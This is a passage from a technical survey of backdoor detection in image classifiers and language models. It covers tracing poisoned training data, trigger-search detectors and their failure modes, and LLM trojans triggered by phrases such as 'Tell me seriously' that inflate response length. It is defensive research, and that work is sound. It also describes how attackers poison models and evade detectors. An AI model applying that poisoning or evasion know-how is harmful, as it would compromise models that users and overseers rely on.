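Across six types of attack on image and malware classifiers, Shan and colleagues report more than 98.4% precision (the share of flagged items that really are poisoned) and 96.8% recall (the share of poisoned items that the method flags). They put precision first because wrongly flagging an item could lead to an accusation against an honest supplier. The altered search in the chessboard attack had a precision of only about 53% on the wide network. The methods were tested on different attacks and started from different evidence, so these figures don't rank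 them, but they show how much a captured attack image can help.

The method explains only the misclassification the defender has observed. If a second attacker has planted another backdoor in the same network, the poisoned images that created it stay in the training set until someone notices that attack too.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) also emphasises that removing only some of the responsible images may not be enough. It too starts from one affected test image, but uses a modified form of influence functions to find the training points to remove. One of its tests uses a CIFAR-100 training set in which only 125 of the 50,000 images are poisoned.

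*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) instead splits each captured image into a clean image and a trigger. The split has to meet two conditions that the original search confused. The network should classify the clean image correctly, and the trigger should cause the misclassification when added to other clean images. The method improves the two parts in turn, so that a better estimate of one helps it estimate the other.

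All the recovered clean images were classified correctly, compared with 38% for an earlier method. The recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for the earlier method. The method needs about ten captured images per attack, a small clean set (such as 100 images per network), and an image generator trained on similar pictures.

Cheng and colleagues use the recovered triggers to build detectors for the same type of attack in other networks. They don't try to clean the training set, because the attacker may own it. Their detectors reached about 90% accuracy on attacks where existing trigger searches sometimes scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. For a buyer without training data, such a detector may be more useful than a list of poisoned images.

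In federated learning, no central defender holds the participants' training images, so the most useful answer may be which participants poisoned the shared model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first method for identifying them. It also starts from a misclassified input.

### Finding poisoned images in 2026

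Recent methods find poisoned images more reliably, but they still use the training set, not just the finished network. *SCR*, from November 2026, found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average across 12 attacks and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean ones, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In some of these attacks, the poisoned images had correct labels.

SCR approximates each training image's internal features in the network using those of trusted clean images, then examines the remainders. Remainders from images with a trigger should point in a similar direction, while those from ordinary images should vary. Networks retrained on the cleaned data came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy possible with perfect removal, although some individual classes lost more. SCR handles attacks with a single target class, with several targets left to future work. Unlike the altered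 search, it needs clean images.

Another approach uses how quickly the network learns each image. A trigger is usually easier to learn than the varied appearance of trucks, so doctored images tend to have a low loss early in training. Abbasi and colleagues describe a defence that isolates these low-loss images early and later makes the network unlearn them. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean images are just as easy to learn, so no fixed cut-off on the loss separates the two groups exactly.

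That paper's solution is to deliberately strengthen the backdoor. It selects the half of the training set with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poisoned images, and trains the network to do badly on the other half. More of the poisoned images then have a low loss, and the defender can use the strongly backdoored network as a reference for filtering them out. The defender then trains the final network on the remaining images.

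According to *RPP* (2026), uneven class sizes in the training set let an attacker succeed with fewer poisoned images, while existing defences detect less and raise more false alarms. CIFAR-10 doesn't test this because every class has exactly 5,000 training images. *RPP* offers a detector for poisoned images with a mathematical guarantee, reportedly the first of its kind. It distinguishes this task from inspecting a finished model, as *CBD* does with its simulated networks, because a guarantee about whether a model has a backdoor doesn't identify which training images are poisoned.

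## Does the search work for visible triggers, other distortions and text?

The class-pair detector searches for a small pattern to add to the pixels, so it can miss a trigger that is a visible object or that alters the image in some other way, and it can't search for words. Researchers have built versions of the search for all three cases. These did well in their inventors' tests, but each relies on new assumptions about the attack.

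### Why size is the wrong score for a visible object

An object such as the tennis ball in the chihuahua photographs changes the pixels a lot. In a CIFAR-10 image, an 8×8-pixel object that changes each colour value by 0.3 has an L2 norm of about 4.2. In the earlier experiment with overly strong chessboards, pairs of classes without a backdoor needed changes with an average norm of only 1.24. Judged by norm, a pair with this object as its trigger would look less suspicious than a clean pair.

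The detector detected those chessboard patterns by finding much fainter copies of them, but this is less likely to work for a pasted object. The attacker pastes the ball in different positions and against different backgrounds, so no single pattern of changes adds the ball to every chihuahua photograph.

A detector could instead search for an object and its outline together, as Neural Cleanse does. In their 2020 paper on visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues point out that this search has no natural starting point, whereas an additive search can start from zero. It may therefore start badly and end with a large, scattered pattern unrelated to the trigger. Even a good reconstruction might not be unusual in size.

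### Fixing the size and counting the errors

The class-pair detector fixes the fraction of images that must change class and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. For visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues instead fix the size of a square patch and look for the pattern inside it that causes the most images to be misclassified. The score is the fraction of images misclassified with this pattern, which they call the maximum achievable misclassification fraction (MAMF).

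For a pair of classes (s, t) and a patch $w$ pixels wide, let the mask $m_w$ be 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. The search looks for the pattern $u$ that solves

$$\max_{u}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s} p\big(t\mid (1-m_w)\odot x+m_w\odot u\big)$$

As in the original search, the probability of class t is a smooth substitute for the number of misclassified images. If $u^*$ is the pattern found, the MAMF is

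$$\rho_{st}(w)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\mathbf{1}\big(f((1-m_w)\odot x+m_w\odot u^*)=t\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ contains only clean images that the network classifies correctly. The mask is fixed, so the problem is easier than the one Neural Cleanse solves.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a position for the square, such as the top left corner, and use it for every image.
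2. For each pair of classes, run the search at several widths between 8% and 22% of the image's width.
3. Average the resulting fractions for each pair.
4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, report a backdoor between the two classes of that pair.

For CIFAR-10, the patch widths are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels, so the detector runs 450 searches. The largest patch covers just under 5% of the image.

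The upper limit on the patch's width matters because the search can produce any pattern inside the square. In a large enough square, it could produce a cat's face, and even a clean network might then label most of the dogs as cats. The patch therefore has to be smaller than the objects the network recognises. For a new dataset, Xiang and colleagues suggest widening the patch until about half of the pairs reach a modest MAMF, such as 0.4, and using that width as the limit.

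#### Does the trigger work in any position?

The detector puts its patch in a corner, even if the attacker's trigger was a ball that usually lay on the grass. This can work because an attacker who wants the ball to look natural has to vary its position across training images, so the network learns to respond to it wherever it appears.

Xiang and colleagues trained networks with nine visible triggers. They placed eight of the triggers at random in the test images, and the attacks still succeeded 84% to 99% of the time. They placed the ninth, a pair of sunglasses, on people's faces.

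The result was very different for a network trained with a butterfly that was always in the bottom left corner. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the butterfly in that corner, but 47.8% when it was one row higher, 14.4% when it was one column to the right, and 4.1% at random positions. A patch search in another corner could well miss such a backdoor. A defender could repeat the search in several places, which would take proportionally more computation.

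#### Does part of the trigger work?

The patch may also be smaller than the attacker's object, so the search works only if the network responds to part of the trigger or an imperfect copy of it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with the whole trigger, with strong random noise added to the trigger, and with only its central 36%.

| Dataset | Source and target | Trigger | Whole | Noisy | Cropped |
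|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cat, dog | Bug | 99% | 54% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deer, horse | Butterfly | 98% | 88% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane, bird | Rainbow | 96% | 24% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog, bird | Bug and butterfly | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truck, automobile | Gas tank | 98% | 32% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Road, bed | Marmot | 92% | 83% | 69% |
| Oxford-IIIT (pets) | Chihuahua, Abyssinian | Tennis ball | 84% | 28% | 62% |
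| SVHN (house numbers) | 3, 8 | Bullet holes | 91% | 67% | 21% |
| PubFig (faces) | Barack Obama, Cristiano Ronaldo | Sunglasses | 93% | 80% | 27% |

The damage clearly weakened most of the triggers, but every one kept some effect. The detector can also do better than a crop, because it searches for the most effective pattern that fits the available space. A crop of the centre may remove the features that matter most, such as the edges of a rainbow.

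### Results for the nine visible triggers

Xiang and colleagues ran the detector on the nine attacked networks and nine clean counterparts. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups perfectly, and in every attacked network the highest-scoring pair was the attacker's actual source and target classes. Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine attacks, even though the researchers tuned it separately for each attack. This was expected because every attack had a single source class. In three further networks, where every class except the target was a source, the new detector's scores were again well above those of the clean networks.

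An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't need the other pairs of classes to estimate a null distribution. But there is limited evidence that one threshold suits every network. There were no false alarms on nine clean networks, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%, and the researchers identified the range from 0.6 to 0.8 after seeing the scores.

The search needs more clean images than the additive version. The researchers used 200 per class for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and between 9 and 50 for the other datasets. For the bug trigger, the gap between the attacked and clean networks was clear with more than 10 images per class. With fewer, the search could easily find a patch that made the clean network misclassify nearly all of them. Xiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold in that case, but this seems backwards, because clean networks score higher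 when images are scarce and a lower threshold would flag more of them.

They suggest running this detector alongside the one for faint additive triggers, and call the pair a complete solution for inconspicuous triggers. That leaves out triggers that warp the image or change its style, because these are neither pasted objects nor fixed patterns of added values.

### Searching after the first layer

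One way to allow for an unknown embedding is to stop searching over pixels. Xiang and colleagues tried this in their paper on the class-pair detector. They split the network in two. The first part, $f_1$, turns an image into internal features, and the second turns those features into class probabilities. The search then looks for a common change to the features:

$$J_{st}(v)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}p\big(t\mid f_1(x)+v\big)$$

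The rest of the detector stays the same. A trigger has to alter the features to change the network's answer, whether the attacker added it, pasted it or multiplied the pixels by it. If the alteration is similar from image to image, a small common change to the features should imitate it.

With the network split after the first convolutional layer, the more general search detected 88% of the four-pixel attacks and all of the chessboard attacks, whether they had one source class or nine. It raised no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, so it was about as accurate as the pixel search on the triggers that the pixel search was built for.

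Another attack multiplied pixel values by 1.02 in a chessboard pattern. This raises a mid-grey value of 0.50 to 0.51 but leaves black unchanged, so the size of the change depends on the image. The internal search detected the attack and identified the right pair, with a p-value of about $2\times10^{-13}$. The pixel search also worked, presumably because such a faint multiplication is close to an addition. For pasted patches, only the internal search succeeded.

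The defender learns which classes the backdoor connects but can't see what the trigger looks like, because the search returns a set of feature values and not a picture.

### Learning how the trigger alters the image

Searching inside the network still assumes that the trigger adds roughly the same values to the features of every image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents *FeatureRE*, a method that assumes only that a small group of features has nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the image. The researchers saw this pattern in networks with six kinds of backdoor, including some whose triggers warp the image and some whose triggers differ from image to image.

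Their detector trains a second neural network, $F$, to alter images in the way that a trigger might. Let $A$ be the inspected network up to its last convolutional layer and $B$ the remainder. The mask $m$ selects a few of the features that $A$ produces, and $q$ holds the average values of those features on the altered images. For each pair of classes, the detector solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot q\big),\,t\Big)$$

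subject to three limits:

- The altered image $F(x)$ must stay close to $x$.
- The selected features must vary little from one altered image to another.
- The mask may cover only a small share of the features, 5% by default.

Without these limits, $F$ could learn to add features of the target class $t$ to every image, which would make a clean network misclassify them too. If the network classifies more than 80% of the altered images as $t$, the detector reports a backdoor.

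With 10 clean images per class, the method correctly identified 93% of networks as clean or backdoored on average. Half the networks in each test set were backdoored, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 98% for ordinary patches, 93% for a colour filter, 93% for warping and 95% for triggers that differ from image to image. K-Arm, the bandit method that searches for patches, scored 100% on patches but only 50%, 73% and 55% on the other three. The new method's accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 10 clean images per class.

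An attacker who controls training can break the assumption about stable features. Wang and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that tied the trigger's features to those of the ordinary image, and detection accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.3% to 87.4% and attack success from almost 100% to 93.7%.

### Separating ordinary features from trigger features

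*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two later approaches. UNICORN converts images into other representations and searches for the trigger there, so that one framework can cover several kinds of embedding. BTI-DBF drops the separate search for each target class. It first divides the network's features into those the network needs for correct answers and the rest, where a trigger should have its effect. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the first group of features barely changes and the second changes a lot.

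To divide the features, BTI-DBF looks for a mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

where $g(x)$ are the features before the last layer $h$, and $y$ is the correct label. The network should classify well with the features inside the mask and badly with those outside it. Xu and colleagues noticed that nothing limits the size of the mask. It can grow until it includes every feature, which leaves none to blame on a trigger. They found that BTI-DBF could miss even simple pasted patches, whose features differ less from ordinary ones, and that penalising large masks fixed the problem.

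The detector BAN disturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The errors spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall in the target class in a backdoored one, because the disturbance partly activates the backdoor. BAN strengthens this effect by passing on only the features outside the mask, and flags the network if its predictions concentrate on one class.

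In the BAN paper's tests, BAN's detection rate was about 10% higher on average than BTI-DBF's, and it ran 1.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on a 200-class version of ImageNet. BAN can detect a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger, but like the other methods in this group, it needs the network's weights and some clean images.

Testing every possible target is impractical for models such as CLIP, which can match a picture with any text. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first computes one perturbation that disrupts the model's answers on as many images as possible. Such a perturbation tends to exploit the weakness a backdoor creates, so the method picks the label whose share of the predictions rises most and reconstructs a trigger for that label alone. Repairing the model with this trigger cut the success rate of one strong attack from 98.4% to 0.5%. The method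 would pick a label in a clean model too, so the choice of a label doesn't by itself show that there was an attack.

### Why text needs a different search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gradient descent works by making small changes, which are possible for pixel values but not for tokens. Trying every phrase isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

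*CSO-LLM*, from June 2026, adapts the search to language models used as classifiers. The model receives a text and an instruction, such as a film review and "What is the sentiment of this review?", and replies with one of a fixed set of single-token answers. These answers serve as the classes. The clean set is a small collection of correctly labeled texts (50 in the tests).

The main example is a backdoor that makes a model call negative reviews positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously" follows the instruction. To test a candidate phrase $z$ for target answer $t$, the detector measures

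$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}}\big[p(y_x\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ contains the clean texts whose correct answer $y_x$ isn't $t$. A phrase with no effect scores near 1, and one that reliably produces the wrong answer scores near −1. This is the same kind of margin that MM-BD uses for images, with the sign reversed.

#### Words that already mean the answer

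The margin alone neither revealed the trigger nor distinguished a poisoned model from a clean one, because many ordinary words also changed the answer. In the poisoned model, the single tokens that pushed negative reviews furthest towards "positive" included "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". The token "seriously", part of the real trigger, ranked only 830th of about 30,000. In the clean model, the top tokens included "loves" and "masterpiece", and they worked about as well.

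An attacker has good reason to avoid words typical of the target answer. A negative review that contains "magnificent" looks odd, and a filter that checks for out-of-place words can remove it. The search should therefore ignore such words, but few subjects have a complete list of them. Using the poisoned model to identify them doesn't help, because it gave the trigger word "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive. A filter based on that probability would probably discard the trigger too.

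*CSO-LLM* instead adapts the penalty that Yang and colleagues use for images. It penalises a phrase for moving the model's internal features in the same direction as a genuine change of answer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features at the last token of a prompt. For each text $x$ with another answer and each text $x'$ whose correct answer is $t$, the detector compares two directions:

$$C_t(z)=\text{average of }\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

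The first direction is the effect of adding the phrase, and the second leads from a negative review to a real positive one. As with images, the penalty should affect a real trigger much less than it affects a word such as "magnificent". The search minimises $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$.

The table shows the effect for four tokens, with $\lambda=50$.

| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
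|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The combined score is about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously". On its own, "seriously" only weakly affects the answer, so the search has to keep it long enough to find the words that go with it.

#### Building up a phrase

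The token search first scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It continues with longer phrases until the score improves by less than 5%.

A faster version searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Because these numbers can change gradually, gradient descent works again. The resulting embedding may not match any real word, so this version can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger's text.

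Both versions base the final decision on the margins of the best candidates. With at least five possible answers, they test whether the largest margin is an outlier, as MM-BD does. With fewer, they compare the largest margin with a fixed threshold, which was 0.9 in the tests.

The defender also has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer at which to measure features. *CSO-LLM* makes copies of the suspect model and plants a known backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in half of them. The defender then picks the settings that find this backdoor without flagging the other copies. If the original model already has a backdoor, all the copies probably have it too, but the defender still has a known backdoor to look for.

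### How well the text search works

The tests used four models, with roughly 80 million to 4 billion parameters, to classify film reviews by sentiment (two possible answers) and Yahoo questions by topic (seven). The triggers were the phrase "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target answer. The table totals the results across all settings. PICCOLO and DBS are two earlier trigger searches for text.

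| Method | Poisoned models detected, of 480 | Clean models flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Token search | 448 (93%) | 5 |
| Embedding search | 412 (86%) | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 239 (50%) | 8 |
| DBS | 164 (34%) | 54 |
| Margin without penalty | 14 (3%) | 76 |

The last row uses the same token search without the penalty on words typical of the target answer, so almost all of the improvement comes from that penalty. PICCOLO was a reasonable alternative for the reviews, where it detected 70% of the attacks, but it detected only 22% with seven topics.

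The token search also recovered much of the real trigger. For "Tell me seriously", it found between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens in each group of ten models, while the margin alone found at most 15. For "mb", it recovered the trigger in at least eight of every ten models. The recovered tokens can help repair a model or spot the trigger in incoming prompts.

The method can fail when the attacker chooses trigger words that suit the target answer. With the trigger "magnificent", the token search still detected all ten models and the embedding search detected eight. With "fabulous magnificent", both missed all ten. *CSO-LLM* notes that this attack is less stealthy. Other positive words, such as "outstanding", also activated the backdoor, with a typical success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral trigger. A filter for out-of-place words removed both trigger words from incoming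 text, but it runs only while the model is in use. A defender who inspects the model only before then would still approve it.

The token search is also slow, taking about 23 hours on one NVIDIA A100 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding search. To save time, the researchers searched only English tokens, about 58,000 of the 150,000 in one model's vocabulary, because text in another script would look suspicious in an English prompt. An attacker willing to take that risk could use a trigger in another script, which the search would never try.

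### Triggers that make answers longer

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers for the search to test. In October 2026, some of the same researchers extended the search to one kind of backdoor in these models, where the trigger changes the length of the response but not its meaning. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that summarise documents so that they write a long summary when the user asks for a terse one and the prompt contains the trigger. The summary is still accurate, but the user pays for the extra tokens, and some companies charge five times as much for output as for input.

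The attacker altered only 2% of the training examples that ask for a terse summary. The trigger "Tell me seriously" or just "seriously" made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long and news summaries 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, "Tell me seriously" changed the length by less than 7%.

When the trigger was "Briefly" instead of the usual "Tersely", similar words such as "succinctly" also activated the backdoor. A user who wanted a short answer could therefore easily set it off by accident.

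In the detector, a request for a terse summary takes the place of the source class, and a long response takes the place of the target class. The clean set consists of documents with both a short and a long reference summary. For each candidate phrase, the detector calculates how much longer the model's responses are than the short references:

$$\Delta L(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(|M(x_j,z)|-\ell_j\big)$$

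Here $N$ is the number of documents, $|M(x_j,z)|$ is the length of the response to document $x_j$ with phrase $z$, and $\ell_j$ is the length of its short reference. Words such as "detailed" and "exhaustive" cause the same trouble as "magnificent" because they lengthen responses even in clean models, where ten such words made the summaries 5.5 to 8.3 times as long. The detector therefore subtracts a penalty for phrases that move the internal features from terse requests towards verbose ones. In one poisoned model, the penalty raised "seriously" from 150th place to 7th and lowered "Expanded" from 1st to 100th.

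With the penalty, the search detected 154 of 160 models whose trigger was "seriously" or "Tell me seriously", and falsely flagged 13 of 80 clean models. Without the penalty, it detected all 160 but flagged 66 of the clean models. The 16% false-alarm rate with the penalty is still high for a defender who has to decide about a single model, and is more than twice that of the token search for fixed answers.

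The penalty mattered even more for recovering the trigger. For "Briefly", the search with the penalty found 14 to 19 of the 20 trigger tokens in each group of ten models, and it found none without it. Li and colleagues then repaired the models that had "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" as the trigger. They inserted the recovered phrase into clean examples, kept the original summaries, and trained each model a little further with 150 terse and 150 verbose examples. Afterwards, the real trigger lengthened the responses by at most 14%.

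The full procedure for a three-token trigger, including choosing the settings, takes about as long as 261 scans of the vocabulary. One scan takes 7 to 10 minutes for the smallest model and 15 to 20 minutes for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters, so the total is 30 to 87 hours on one GPU. A defender with ten GPUs could cut this to 3 to 9 hours. The test covers only one possible effect of a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* leaves the general case, where a trigger could make the model write anything, to future work.

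## When does the detector miss a backdoor or accuse a clean model?

Every detector in this family looks for an outlier, such as a pair of classes with an unusually small perturbation or a class with an unusually wide margin. It misses a backdoor that doesn't stand out enough, and it flags a clean model when something harmless looks like an outlier. Both errors were common in the tests that Yang and colleagues published in December 2025, which used the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a working backdoor.

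### A weak backdoor and a distinctive class

Detection depends on how strongly the network responds to a trigger, so a backdoor can be hard to detect even if its trigger is plain to see. The hard cases are triggers that the network has learned just well enough for the backdoor to work. Fifty patched images in a training set of 50,000 were enough for a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time. With so few poisoned images, the trigger may affect the target class's score no more than ordinary features such as wheels and headlights do.

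A distinctive class can cause a false alarm. Suppose most classes in a clean ten-class network have maximum margins between 8 and 12, but "frog" reaches 19 because nothing else in the dataset looks like a frog. MM-BD, which searches for wide margins, may then report a backdoor aimed at "frog".

The "frog" class can also hide a real attack. Suppose a backdoor gives "truck" a margin of 18. The margin of 19 for "frog" is still the largest, and MM-BD leaves out only the largest value when it fits the null distribution. The 18 is therefore included and lengthens the distribution's tail, so 19 may no longer look unusual. MM-BD either misses the attack or names "frog" as the target instead of "truck".

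For the class-pair detector, the trouble comes from look-alike classes such as cats and dogs, which its optional correction only partly allows for.

### Natural backdoors

Some clean networks have shortcuts that work much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network whose training images always showed cows on grass, so it treats grass as evidence for "cow". They came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because nobody planted the shortcut but an attacker can still use it. For example, if a classifier of aerial photographs associates playing fields with schools, the owner of a military base could build a football pitch there to get the base classified as a school.

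In each of the first 12 rounds of TrojAI, between 1% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the competing teams. The share was highest in the first round, with 7 of 50, and in a text round, with 36 of 252.

The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In the text round, half of the misjudged models came from one of the 11 datasets. These are correlations, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly. The link with adversarial training is puzzling because the programme's researchers found that natural triggers were especially common in models without it. Perhaps adversarial training makes a clean model's scores differ from those that detectors treat as normal, without creating a shortcut.

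In a more direct test, the researchers took traffic-sign models and optimised patches of several sizes to make each model misclassify signs. Large patches worked on clean and poisoned models alike, since a patch that covers most of a sign effectively replaces it. The two kinds of model differed more clearly with small patches on the sign, which had the same form as the planted triggers. In some poisoned models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. So natural shortcuts existed, but they were less reliable than planted ones of the same size.

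*Ex-Ray*, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, tries to distinguish injected triggers from ordinary class features. For a possible trigger that moves inputs from class V to class T, it first finds a small set of neurons that accounts for the ordinary difference between the classes. Swapping these neurons' activations between V and T inputs should make the model classify V as T and T as V. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which the trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably just adds ordinary features of T, and Ex-Ray discards it. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, the neuron-stimulating detector, by 17% to 41%.

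### Removing what the class normally looks like

Yang and colleagues build a similar idea into the class-pair search by penalizing ordinary features, an approach they call class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). In a poisoned network, the target class gets its score from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while every other class has only its ordinary features. Suppressing the ordinary features should therefore leave the target class as the outlier.

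Their argument starts with a linear classifier, in which the score of class $k$ on input $y$ is $w_k\cdot y$. A simple detector finds the highest score each class can reach on an input of length 1:

$$\ell_k=\max_{\|y\|=1} w_k\cdot y=\|w_k\|$$

A clean class with strong features can have a longer weight vector than the target and so a higher score. Now suppose that training builds each clean class's vector entirely from that class's own images, while the target's vector also contains a doctored image $b$:

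$$w_k=\sum_i\gamma_i\,y_i^{(k)}\quad(k\ne t),\qquad w_t=\sum_i\gamma_i\,y_i^{(t)}+\alpha b$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ are at least zero and $\alpha$ is positive. The new detector allows only inputs at right angles to every clean training image of the class it is testing, so $y\cdot y_i^{(k)}=0$ for all $i$. For a clean class, each term of $w_k\cdot y$ is then zero, which makes $\ell_k=0$. For the target, the clean terms vanish too, but part of the doctored image remains:

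$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\|b_\perp\|>0$$

Here $b_\perp$ is the part of $b$ that no combination of clean target images can reproduce. Suppose there are three directions (truck features, frog features and the trigger), with weights $(3,0,2)$ for trucks and $(0,5,0)$ for frogs. The simple detector scores trucks 3.6 and frogs 5, so it flags frogs. With the restriction, trucks score 2 and frogs 0, so it flags trucks instead.

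The derivation relies on favorable assumptions. In the usual multi-class perceptron, which Yang and colleagues give as an example training method, training also subtracts images of other classes from $w_k$ whenever the classifier mistakes them for $k$. The clean scores would then shrink without reaching zero. In addition, a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images but each image has only 3,072 pixel values, so the clean images could span the whole space and leave no separate direction for the trigger. The derivation explains the method's design, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

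#### The version for real networks

In practice, the detector works with the network's internal features and replaces the strict restriction with a penalty. It first learns a mask $m_k$ for each class from that class's clean images $\mathcal{D}_k$, much as BTI-DBF learns one mask for all classes. The mask marks the features in $\phi(x)$, taken after the last convolutional layer, that the network needs to recognise the class.

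The penalty on a trial input $z$ is its average similarity to the class's ordinary features:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_t|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_t}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\phi(z),\,m_t\odot\phi(x)\big)\Big)$$

For MM-BD, the search then minimises

$$J_t(z)=-\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\ne t}g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

where the part in square brackets is the margin and $\lambda$ is 400. Neural Cleanse can add the same penalty to its own objective.

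Both details of the penalty improve detection. On attacks with an ordinary patch and one source class, detection fell from 96% to 88% when all classes shared a single mask, and to 70% without the $\max(0,\cdot)$, which prevents the penalty from rewarding inputs that are the opposite of the target class. Results were less sensitive to $\lambda$ and were similar for values from 200 to 800.

### The tests at the lowest poisoning rates

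Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored ones for each kind of attack. For the backdoored networks, they used the smallest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate of roughly 90% or more. They ran each detector five times per network because the searches start from random points. They counted a detection only if the detector named the right target class.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10 when every class except the target was a source. "Varying" triggers differ from image to image. In the "correct labels" attack, the poisoned images keep their true labels. The trigger in the last column reduces the number of colours in the image.

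| Detector | Clean | Patch | Chessboard | Warping | Varying | Correct labels | Fewer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 100 | 26 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| with penalty | 70 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 4 | 18 |
| Class-pair detector | 62 | 0 | 100 | 46 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| with penalty | 72 | 54 | 100 | 62 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| MM-BD | 86 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 30 | 0 |
| with penalty | 96 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 36 |

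The class-pair detector found every chessboard trigger but no patch triggers, which fits its assumption that triggers are additive. More worryingly, it cleared only 62% of clean networks, although it had raised no false alarms in the 100-network experiment of 2020. Two of its inventors ran these tests, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation. Its verdicts can also change between runs, since the 62% would have been a multiple of 10% if every network had received the same verdict in all five runs.

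With the penalty and ten clean images per class, MM-BD cleared 96% of clean networks and detected 92% of the patch backdoors and all the chessboard backdoors. UNICORN, the search that converts images into other representations, cleared only 52% of clean networks. BTI-DBF in its original form cleared none because it always reports a target class.

The low rates on the right of the table are partly due to how little data the attacks poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD with the penalty found 88% of the colour-reducing triggers and all the correctly labelled attacks. But the colour-reducing trigger also fits the method's main assumption poorly. Images with this trigger had an average similarity of 0.63 to the target's ordinary features, not far below the 0.73 for real images of the target class. For the patch, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56.

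Attacks with one source class were harder to detect. Plain MM-BD detected 66% of the patch attacks and 32% of the chessboard attacks, and the penalty raised these rates to 96% and 78%. The class-pair detector still detected every chessboard attack. An attacker who can only supply images could make detection even harder by adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. As these images rose from none to 0.3% of the training set, the attack success rate stayed near 90%, but collateral damage from the patch fell from 54% to 12% and the detection rate of MM-BD with the penalty fell from 96% to 46%.

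#### Traffic signs and TinyImageNet

The next table covers German traffic signs and the first 40 classes of TinyImageNet, again with every class except the target as a source.

| Detector | Signs: clean | Signs: patch | Signs: chessboard | TinyImageNet: clean | TinyImageNet: patch | TinyImageNet: chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 62 | 72 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 74 |
| with penalty | 74 | 82 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 84 |
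| Class-pair detector | 42 | 44 | 78 | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| with penalty | 66 | 42 | 90 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| MM-BD | 76 | 52 | 10 | 78 | 96 | 28 |
| with penalty | 86 | 78 | 48 | 88 | 98 | 48 |

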